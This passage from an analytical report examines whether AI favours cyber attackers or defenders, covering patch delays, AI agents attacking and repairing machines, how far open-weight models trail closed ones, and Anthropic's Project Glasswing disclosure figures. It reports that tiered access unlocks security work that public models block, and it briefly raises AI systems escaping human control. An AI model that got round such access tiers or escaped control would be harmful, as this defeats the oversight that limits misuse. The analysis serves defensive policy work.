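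Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." This is the hopeful outcome in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which defenders eventually find every flaw. Firefox hasn't reached that point yet, since GPT-6 Cyber found another 81 flaws there by early November. The file-transfer program curl may be closer. Its developers had already run several AI tools over the code, and Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, according to Epoch AI. Curl is only one program, and an unusually well-checked one, but this result is what you would expect if the supply of flaws in a program can run low.

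### A contest with both sides at once

These experiments test attack and repair separately. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, put AI agents on both sides of 23 matches on Hack The Box, a training site for security specialists. The two teams received identical vulnerable machines, and each team had one agent attacking the other's machine and one defending its own. All the agents ran Claude Sonnet 4, and each match lasted 15 minutes.

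| Measure of success | Teams that achieved it, of 46 |
|---|---|
| Attack: got into the other team's machine | 13 (28.3%) |
| Defence: repaired at least one flaw | 25 (54.3%) |
| Defence: repaired a flaw and kept the machine's services running | 11 (23.9%) |
| Defence: the same, and nobody got in | 7 (15.2%) |

Defenders had a statistically significant lead by the loosest measure, but it disappeared once they also had to keep services running. Balassone and colleagues present the result as evidence against the claim that AI favours attackers, but the evidence is weak. Attackers led 13 to 7 by the strictest measure, and there were too few matches to distinguish that lead from chance. It would be significant if the same percentages held over four times as many matches. The defending agents also began with full control of their machines, while the attackers began with only an address.

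More than half the defenders who repaired a flaw failed to keep everything running throughout the match. Real operators take so long to install updates partly because they fear the same kind of disruption.

### The step that AI hasn't shortened

Suppose a flaw becomes public and attackers need 20 days to build an exploit. Defenders need 10 days to assess the problem, 14 to write a fix and 60 to install it everywhere, or 84 days in total. This gives attackers a 64-day window. Now suppose AI speeds up these steps.

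| Illustrative case | Attackers ready | Defenders protected | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | day 20 | day 84 | 64 days |
| Attackers 20 times faster | day 1 | day 84 | 83 days |
| Assessing and fixing also 10 times faster | day 1 | day 62.4 | 61.4 days |
| Installing also twice as fast | day 1 | day 32.4 | 31.4 days |
| Installing 10 times as fast instead | day 1 | day 8.4 | 7.4 days |

With AI helping both sides but not with installation, the window hardly changes. Even if assessing and fixing took no time at all, the defenders' lag couldn't fall below 60 days. In general, if AI makes a share $s$ of a lag $L$ faster by a factor of $k$, the new lag is

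$$L\left(1 - s + \frac{s}{k}\right).$$

Here $s$ is 24/84, or about 29%, so speeding up the first two steps can cut the lag by at most that much, however good the AI becomes. Doubling the speed of installation saves more time than making the earlier steps instantaneous.

The attackers' gain is limited too, because they can save at most the 20 days they used to need, unless AI also lets them find flaws before defenders do. So in this example AI could lengthen the window to at most 84 days, while fast installation could almost close it. This gives some reason for optimism about where the balance ends up.

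The example is too favorable to defenders in one way. It counts both sides' time from when the flaw becomes public, but people who find flaws usually report them privately, and the maker has a fix ready before attackers learn anything. Attackers then start work when the fix is released. With the same figures, the window is 40 days without AI (60 days to install the fix, minus the 20 attackers need) and 59 days if AI cuts the attackers' time to one day. Faster assessment and fixing don't shorten this window, because both steps are finished before it opens. They do reduce the chance that an attacker finds the flaw first, but they also produce more fixes for attackers to study.

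Testing and restarts make updates slow to install. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) lists monitoring, checking alerts, coordinating a response and installing updates as the defensive activities that will be the hardest to speed up, because they involve several teams and a careless change can do damage.

Defenders' delays could shrink. Testing updates is one of the main causes of delay, and AI agents could do it overnight on a copy of a company's systems. Microsoft already ships some Windows fixes that don't need a restart. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a possible later stage in which organisations' own AI agents find and repair flaws in the software they run, without waiting for an official fix from its maker. But each organisation would then have to judge the repair for itself, and Shen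 and colleagues' results suggest that many would accept bad ones.

Makers can also shorten the time between a fix becoming visible to attackers and reaching users. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. If a fix is visible a week before users receive it, an attacker who needs 48 hours to develop an attack still has five days to use it, so Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. Another approach is to depend less on speed. The standard protections that cut Codex's break-ins from 20 to two were in the programs before any particular flaw became known. Lbath and colleagues graded 15 proposed responses to AI-assisted attacks and found the most support for established secure design practices and the least for responses that rely on AI.

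### Organisations with old systems and few staff

Most organisations can't do what Mozilla did. These "trailing-edge organizations", as Murphy and Stone call them, depend on old software, understaff and underfund security, and install updates slowly. In the British government survey they cite, 40% of businesses used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

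The bottleneck is worst for equipment that can't be updated at any time. Xiao and colleagues mention factory controllers and medical devices, which often have fixed maintenance dates or accept updates only from their manufacturer. Suppose a hospital can take a scanner offline once every 90 days, and fixes come out at random times in between. If attackers need 20 days after a fix comes out to exploit the flaw, the hospital installs 22% of fixes in time and is exposed for an average of 27 days per fix. If attackers need one day, it installs about 1% in time and is exposed for an average of 44 days. An AI tool that explains each flaw to the hospital's staff within minutes wouldn't change these figures, because the staff would still have to wait for the next maintenance date.

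Many of these organisations have been safe mainly because attacking them wasn't worth the trouble. Suppose a company would pay a $100,000 ransom, and a criminal thinks an attack has a 5% chance of succeeding. The attack has an expected value of $5,000 to the criminal. If it takes $8,000 of skilled labour, nobody attempts it, but if AI brings the cost down to $1,000, it becomes profitable. In the weighted exposure formula from earlier, attack activity $a(t)$ rises from nearly zero while the unprotected share $u(t)$ stays the same. A company in this position can't conclude from its past safety that its defences work, because few people have tested them.

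Murphy and Stone's criticism of theories that assume defenders will invest soon enough is persuasive for companies that run their own software and machines. It is weaker for small firms that do everything through a web browser and a large provider's online services, because the provider installs most of the fixes. The most exposed organisations are probably those in between, such as hospitals, water companies and manufacturers, which have too much of their own equipment to leave security to a supplier but not enough staff to look after it.

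### What attackers have done so far

If AI had already transformed attacks, public records should show signs of it. Lbath and colleagues examined a decade of these records, including more than 300,000 entries in the public catalogue of flaws and the timelines of about 1,400 private reports to software makers. The number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026, and reports of serious flaws that had survived for a decade or more became several times as frequent. But neither the time from report to fix nor the time from disclosure to attack had changed noticeably. This adds to the suspicion that part of the fall in VulnCheck's median came from the increase in newly disclosed flaws.

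Garrity looked at 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, by the end of June 2026. That is close to the 1.4% that VulnCheck reports for all flaws in the same half-year. Garrity concludes that AI-found flaws are not inherently more dangerous than others, and that the warnings about AI are stronger than the evidence supports.

This is reassuring because people found and reported most of these flaws before any known attack used them, which is how AI is supposed to help defence. Attacks within a month of publication also held steady while disclosures rose sharply. Attackers evidently couldn't, or didn't care to, use most of what AI found. But if the reason was a shortage of skilled attackers, the exploit-building experiments suggest that this kind of limit is about to disappear.

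The comparison between 1.3% and 1.4% is also imprecise. The rate for AI-found flaws is based on only fourteen cases, so the true rate could be anywhere between about 0.7% and 2.2%. VulnCheck's general figure counts all the flaws that attackers began to use in the half-year, including ones published years earlier, and divides that count by the number of flaws published in the half-year, whereas the AI-found flaws are mostly recent. Of roughly 35,000 flaws published in those six months, about 200, or 0.6%, had a known attack within a month. So attackers may be using AI-found flaws more often than other flaws of the same age. This needn't mean that AI finds worse flaws, since people tend to aim it at popular software, which attackers also prefer.

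The list also leaves out the cases that would be most worrying, in which attackers use AI to find flaws. It includes only flaws whose finders publicly credited AI, which attackers don't do. If investigators later catch such an attack, the flaw enters the records as an ordinary zero-day.

The main reason for caution is that Garrity's data end in June 2026. Mythos Preview was restricted to selected users for most of the period they cover, and GLM 5.3 did not come out until August. The data therefore show what happened while defenders had most of the access to the strongest models. They are little guide to what happens once anyone can download a model that exploits Firefox for $1,000. Attackers may also exploit more of these flaws later. If AI has made attackers much faster, the first sign in the records for late 2026 and 2027 should be a rise in the number of flaws exploited within days of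 a fix.

### Where the experts disagree

Most experts expect AI to help both sides, but they differ over which side's limits will matter more. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published Lohn's study of the cyber balance, thinks there is no single answer because attackers and defenders have too many different goals. It expects AI to make computer systems larger and more complicated, which gives defenders more to protect, but also to take over tasks that now overwhelm them. Defenders could gain more from AI than attackers do because they control the systems under attack and can delay and obstruct intruders, provided they keep up with the faster discovery of flaws.

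CSET's argument depends mostly on that condition. Defenders can plausibly meet it where updates install automatically, but not in a hospital that does maintenance quarterly. CSET's forecast could therefore be wrong for many organizations even if it is right about the technology.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, is more worried. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) accepts that AI has on balance helped defenders so far, but gives three reasons why that may change:

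- The strongest models are expensive to run, and a defender has to run them over everything while an attacker can pick one part.
- AI may come to carry out whole attacks without people. Sophisticated attacks now take months of planning, which CNAS thinks is one reason they played a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.
- AI makes mistakes, and attackers can tolerate them more easily.

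The cost argument is weaker for widely shared software than for private systems. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000. The runs turned up a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. Any large software maker can afford that, and one repair protects every user. But a company with millions of lines of its own old code has no one to share the search costs with, and it must also pay people to act on the results.

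The argument from mistakes is the strongest of the three, and the experiments support it. If an attacker tries to exploit ten flaws and succeeds with each 20% of the time, as Codex did, the chance that at least one attempt works is 89%, assuming the attempts are independent. On the same assumption, a defender whose repairs are right 59% of the time has about a 0.5% chance of getting all ten right. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because human reviewers catch some bad repairs and the two tests used different flaws. Still, a 20% success rate is already useful to an attacker, and defenders have to check repairs that are right only 59% of the time, which lengthens their lag further.

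The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, expect AI to favour attackers in the near term and possibly defenders later. They compare the present with the late 1990s, when companies connected their computers to the internet much faster than they learned to secure them. Security improved largely after serious incidents created pressure for better software, professional training and regulation. The comparison supports the forecast of a dangerous early period, but it is less reassuring about how that period ends, because those improvements took many years and, as the current figures on patching show, never reached everyone.

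Carlini and colleagues also forecast early trouble and later safety, but they expect the safety to come from a different mechanism, with defenders using AI to remove flaws before new code ships. This is the best reason for long-run optimism, because a flaw that never reaches users leaves no fix for attackers to study and avoids the slow step of getting operators to install one. It doesn't help software that is already running, some of which will stay in use for decades. The safer period could arrive within a few years for a browser that replaces itself every week, but a factory controller that nobody updates may not become safer until somebody replaces the machine.

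## How long a head start do defenders get, and what have they done with it?

The strongest AI models usually reach a few companies and their chosen partners months before anyone can download an equally capable one. Defenders can use those months to find and repair flaws. How much that helps depends on how long the delay lasts and how much they can repair in that time.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner bases the idea of an adaptation buffer on how the cost of AI changes. Training the best model gets more expensive every year, but once one developer has reached a given level of ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. She writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. So nobody can count on high costs to limit who has a particular dangerous ability,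 such as helping a novice attack a power grid.

If the first developer spends $C$ to reach a capability, and the cost of matching it falls by a factor of $r$ every year, a group with a budget of $b$ can afford to match it after

$$t = \frac{\ln(C/b)}{\ln r}$$

years. A group with 1 million dollars would need two years to match a capability that first cost 100 million if costs fall tenfold a year, and 4.2 years if they fall threefold. In practice the wait is often shorter, because as soon as one well-funded company publishes an open-weight model, everyone else can have the capability for the price of running it.

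During the wait, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. If the buffer lasts $B$ and defenders need a time $L$ to adapt, counted from the same day, attackers get a window of

$$W = \max(0,\; L - B).$$

This is the earlier window formula, with the buffer as the time attackers need. Toner suggests ways to use that time, though she stresses that she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. Against cyberattacks, governments could train the operators of critical infrastructure and plan for recovery, and companies could build the best models into widely used security software. Against biological attacks, her suggestions include screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and developing drugs that work on many viruses.

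Toner gives two ways the buffer can be lengthened. One is to delay its end with limited restrictions, for instance when developers keep their newest models private and open equivalents appear only months or years later. The other is to start it earlier through better forecasting. AI companies already test how much their models help people with the steps of making a biological weapon, and Toner thought the results gave clear enough warning about known pathogens that defenders should start preparing.

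Toner doubts that any of this would be enough if AI advanced very fast. Several new threats could arrive within a few years, in the middle of economic and political upheaval. Someone could also discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave defenders hardly any time to adapt. She is even less hopeful about AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

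### Restriction for years or for months

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) for keeping dangerous AI out of the hands of terrorists and criminals altogether. They propose tracking advanced chips, guarding the parameters of dangerous models against theft, and building safeguards into the models people can use. As Toner describes it, the usual reasoning behind such plans is that AI could make mass-casualty attacks much easier, some people would certainly try them, society can't reliably stop them, and a single success could kill millions. She accepts all of that but not the conclusion that lasting restriction is the only answer.

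She objects that restriction gets harder every year. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could watch the enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a fixed level of AI capability would similarly become more invasive and less effective.

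This is a strong argument against relying on restriction, but it doesn't show that adaptation will work. If defenders need longer than any buffer they can get, $L - B$ stays positive however well they use the time, and even a leaky restriction may be justified. The long search for an HIV vaccine suggests that biology could be such a case. In software, where a fix often exists within weeks, Toner's approach looks better.

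The two camps also disagree less than they seem to. When Toner presses people who call for nonproliferation, many say they want a delay of a year or two before open releases, protection against Chinese theft, and time for defenders to prepare. She supports short delays too, and thinks export controls on chips could limit how many groups can train the most advanced models. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do disagree with her, because they want lasting restrictions.

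### What has to happen in the interval

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes adaptation as a repeating cycle. People identify and assess a risk, develop responses, put them into use, and start again as AI changes. A response can make harmful use less likely, stop it from doing harm, or limit the damage afterwards. For a ransomware attack on a hospital, these could be arresting the gang, installing the security update that keeps it out, and keeping backups it can't reach.

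As with software fixes, the speed of defenders' response depends most on its slowest step, and a new model can arrive before they have finished responding to the last one. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. By August, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), customers could scan their code with its successor, and by October the company was offering another version.

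### How far behind are open-weight models?

For cyberattacks, defenders' head start depends mainly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which puts the gap at 4 to 7 months. That is down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

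The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what compiled code does. The easiest are meant for technically minded beginners, and the eight hardest call for about ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. Another open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, matched a model released five months before it.

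The higher figure comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. The one AISI describes in detail has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to complete, or roughly 20 hours for a human expert. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier.

AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has only a few of them. When a model stalls, it's also unclear whether it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long task. Nobody defends these networks, and a model loses no points for setting off alarms. A real intruder has to avoid being noticed, so a model that does well on a range by trying everything might fail against a company with a security team. The gap between open and closed models in real attacks could therefore be longer or shorter than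 seven months.

Open-weight models were also cheaper. At list prices, a full-length attempt at the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus.

Epoch AI finds a similar gap in general ability. On its index, which combines many tests, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap for any one model is uncertain. Epoch AI scores the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 at about 152, with a plausible range of 148 to 159. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

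AISI warned that its results might not predict how soon open-weight models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The evidence since then is mixed. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did not break into any servers in Wijayadi and colleagues' test, but GLM 5.3 built the Firefox attacks that Ament and colleagues reported.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is much better at hacking than its predecessor. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. That lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, but the previous model had scored 33%. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that anyone has been able to download the new model since 4 November.

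For attacks on Firefox, the head start can be estimated at 16 to 21 weeks, the time between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April and the release of GLM 5.3. The two models faced different tests, so the results don't show that they were equally capable, but the interval fits AISI's range. It was also shorter than Anthropic expected. In June, the company said models with such abilities could become more common within six to twelve months, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations*.

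### Who got early access

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving defenders its strongest models first, is the fullest test so far of how defenders use a head start. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Many of the partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks when Anthropic announced it.

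In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in 15 countries, CyberScoop reports. From August, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code and receive its findings, but could not use the model directly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026).

Starting with large software makers is sensible because their fixes reach the most people. Bruce Schneier, often a critic of the company, wrote in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) that restricting access was in many respects what security researchers have long urged. But a hospital or water company outside the programme gains nothing until a software maker sends it a fix and it installs that fix.

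Glasswing's partners also didn't have this level of ability to themselves for long. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Glasswing was announced. But OpenAI can still cut off users who misuse the model.

### From discovery to repair

Anthropic also scans open-source software itself. Claude first identifies possible flaws. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce each one, judges how serious it is, and writes a report for the people, often volunteers, who maintain the project. Some maintainers ask for the reports without this review. Anthropic normally publishes the details 90 days after reporting a flaw, or about 45 days after a fix if the fix comes sooner.

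| | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | not given | 5,087 |
| Patched, by the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | not given | 202 | 217 |

The May figures for reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the September figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Anthropic (2026) gives the November totals on its dashboard. The ledger is a separate public list of individual findings.

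Between May and November, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. The number of reported flaws not known to be patched roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if no new reports arrived.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May 2026 gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most of the 90-day periods had just begun, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people who repair open-source software already had too much to do. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

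The third reason fits the evidence best. The first no longer holds for the early reports, because the last of their 90-day periods ended on 20 August. Even if all 629 patches known by November were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of the 1,596 early reports would still have no known patch. But 1,129 of those reports had gone to maintainers without review, and many of them may have been false alarms. The number of silent fixes is unknown, though Anthropic uses Claude to look for them.

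According to the update, serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then, so the average probably covers only flaws that were quick to patch, like the averages over closed flaws discussed earlier.

Part of the delay comes before maintainers receive a report. By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 reviewed findings had reached maintainers. Duplicates account for some of the difference. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), its teams also consider how many reports a project already has before they contact it. Reviewing candidates faster would therefore, on its own, mostly move the queue to the maintainers.

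### Faster repairs by firms that own the code

Companies repair their own software much faster. Mozilla's 271 Firefox repairs with Mythos Preview are the clearest case. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported 22 flaws found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier two-week project.

In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, customers patched more than 2,100 flaws using a model that was already on general sale. That is about 100 a day, compared with three a day in the open-source programme. Anthropic says this is mainly because a company can order its own engineers to fix its own code, while someone who reports an open-source flaw has to wait for a volunteer. The comparison is loose because the two groups of flaws may differ in how serious or difficult they are.

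Glasswing's partners found far more flaws than the open-source programme did. Anthropic counts at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The count relies on a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times as large. But the number of flaws found is little guide to how many the partners repaired, and outsiders can't check most of the flaws.

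### What the critics get right

Schneier criticized the May update in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that something about the data seemed fishy, and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. He also rejected the idea that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do. AISI's results don't settle that point, because they show that the model was unusually good at attacks, which is a different skill from finding flaws.

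Some secrecy is unavoidable, because publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding, so outsiders can check later that the company hasn't changed the details. The fingerprint doesn't show whether the finding was important or correct, so Schneier's complaint is still fair.

Garrity's harsher assessment for VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), compares the 217 flaws marked fixed in the ledger with all 37,966 candidates and calls the result a staggering failure. But nobody had told maintainers about most of the candidates, so they couldn't have fixed them. The dashboard's 629 patches are 12% of the flaws reported, which is still low but about 20 times the share in Garrity's comparison.

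He also counts only 15 new fixes between September and November, while the dashboard's total rose by 208. The ledger names a flaw only when its disclosure period ends, which may explain its lower count, though Anthropic doesn't say so. Garrity pointed out the mismatch himself in September, and Anthropic could easily clear it up.

His reading of the duplicates looks wrong. The ledger listed two in September and more than 1,600 in November, and he took this as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic waited. But Anthropic defines a duplicate as a second copy of one of its own findings. It counts flaws that others had already reported as withdrawn, and the 419 withdrawals also include flaws withdrawn for other reasons. Anthropic does acknowledge that it had reported many of the duplicates, so some maintainers had to deal with the same flaw twice.

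Garrity's criticism of the findings' quality is better supported. Anthropic says 94.2% of reviewed findings are real, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't plan to fix. In September he compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

The best single example is curl, a file-transfer program in which Mythos Preview had earlier found just one minor flaw. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 more reports (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). His November summary covered 34 of them, nine of which still needed a verdict. Of the other 25, 19 (76%) weren't security flaws and six were real but minor.

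Curl's code is unusually well checked, so a higher share of the reports to other projects are probably real. Even if only 24% of all the unreviewed reports were real, as at curl, and all the reviewed ones were, maintainers would have received reports of about 2,600 real flaws and patched 24% of them. If every report was real, they patched 12%. Either way, most of the flaws were still unpatched seven months after the launch.

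VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits Anthropic with finding, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It may equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could use them. Both companies have a commercial interest in the matter.

### Is the head start long enough?

Suppose defenders find a flaw on the first day of a head start, and the software's maker releases a fix 14 days after hearing of it. Operators then install the fix at a steady rate. The table shows the share of machines still unprotected when an open-weight model of equal ability arrives, assuming half of all machines get the fix in either 21 or 150 days. These are roughly the fastest and slowest general rates reported earlier.

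| Machines unprotected at the end (illustrative) | Half fixed in 21 days | Half fixed in 150 days |
|---|---|---|
| 4-month head start, flaw reported at once | 3% | 61% |
| 7-month head start, flaw reported at once | 0.2% | 40% |
| 4-month head start, flaw waits 90 days for review | 59% | 93% |
| 7-month head start, flaw waits 90 days for review | 3% | 61% |

Four months is enough for operators who update quickly, as long as they hear of the flaw early. For slow operators, even seven months leaves two in five machines vulnerable. A 90-day wait for review has the same effect as shortening the head start by three months. The table leaves out flaws that nobody has fixed by the end of the head start, including most of those Anthropic reported to open-source projects.

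A head start also can't protect against flaws that defenders publish after it ends. Mozilla used its early access about as well as anyone could have, but fixing old flaws in April could not have prevented GLM 5.3's attacks on Firefox, which started from newly published fixes.

So the measured head start is long enough for a browser maker to repair flaws, but too short for many other organisations. Defenders could improve their position by delaying attackers further, repairing faster, or writing software with fewer flaws.

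### Staged release

An AI company can lengthen the head start by giving trusted defenders more of a model's ability than the public gets. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's generally available models block most security work, but vetted organisations can apply for one of three levels of access.

A 50-task test reported by The Hacker News is some evidence that the blocks work. Opus 5.5 blocked every task at the first prompt for ordinary users, and 46 for organisations with the lowest level of special access. For those with the middle level, it blocked none and completed 34, as many as it did without safeguards. At that level, safety depends almost entirely on how well Anthropic vets users and how well they secure their accounts.

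Staged release disadvantages defenders who don't qualify or don't apply, including many of the small, understaffed organisations that most need help. The blocks can get in the way of these defenders' legitimate work. A private company also decides whose systems get checked first. Staged release stops adding to the head start once an open-weight model catches up, and Moonshot's experience suggests that filtering an open model's training data removes only a little of its hacking ability.

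### Shorter disclosure periods

The usual 90 days of secrecy made sense when few people were likely to find the same flaw. In RAND's older data, outsiders found about 5.7% of secret flaws in a year, or about 1.4% in 90 days. If AI raised the yearly figure to a hypothetical 50%, someone else would have a 16% chance of finding a flaw within 90 days, and an 8% chance within 45. Several people do seem to be finding the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 findings in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

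A shorter deadline helps only if it makes the repair come sooner. If the maintainers are already overloaded, attackers just learn of more flaws before a fix exists, as happened with Zimbra. A shorter deadline would suit a large company with its own security team better than a project run by two volunteers.

Cutting the wait before a report goes out may be a better place to start. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announced a free scanner that sends reports straight to projects that ask for them. By then the company had found over 29,000 candidates but had reviewed only about 6,000. As the table shows, saving 90 days of review can matter a lot. But maintainers then have to do the checking, which can mean sorting through false alarms like Stenberg's. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that many projects already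 have more reports than they can handle, and recommends the service only to those that are keeping up.

### Automatic updates

Faster installation makes the biggest difference in the table. Moving from 150 days to 21 cuts the share of unprotected machines from 61% to 3% within a four-month head start, while extending the head start by three months instead cuts it only to 40%. Cyentia's figures for Google and Microsoft products are consistent with this.

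The drawback is that a bad update also spreads automatically. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Makers can limit such damage by updating a few machines first and watching for trouble, though this delays the full release by some days. AI-written repairs need particular care because they can introduce new flaws, according to work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode that The Hacker News cites.

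For hospital scanners and other machines that can't update quickly, Anthropic's May update recommends older precautions that don't depend on any one fix arriving in time, such as safer default settings, two-factor authentication, and detailed logs for spotting intruders. These require more staff time than money, which is an obstacle for organisations with few staff.

### Code that rules out whole classes of flaw

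Many serious flaws are memory errors, in which a program writes outside the space it has set aside for some data or keeps using space it has already given up. Languages such as C leave it to the programmer to avoid these mistakes. Rust, a newer language, has rules that prevent nearly all of them. About two thirds of the roughly 95 catalogued flaws that Anthropic lists by name are memory errors, so safer languages like Rust could have prevented most of the listed flaws, and nobody would have had to find, report or patch those.

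Google has tried this on a large scale with Android, writing more and more of the new code in memory-safe languages and leaving most of the old code alone. Between 2019 and 2024, memory errors fell from 76% of Android's security flaws to 24%.

That took five years, far longer than any head start measured so far. Programmers have to learn a new language, and replacing old code is expensive and can introduce new mistakes. Switching languages also wouldn't prevent every serious flaw. One of the worst that Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The flaw let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, so a fake bank site would have looked genuine. The code checked certificates incorrectly, a mistake a programmer could have made just as easily in Rust.
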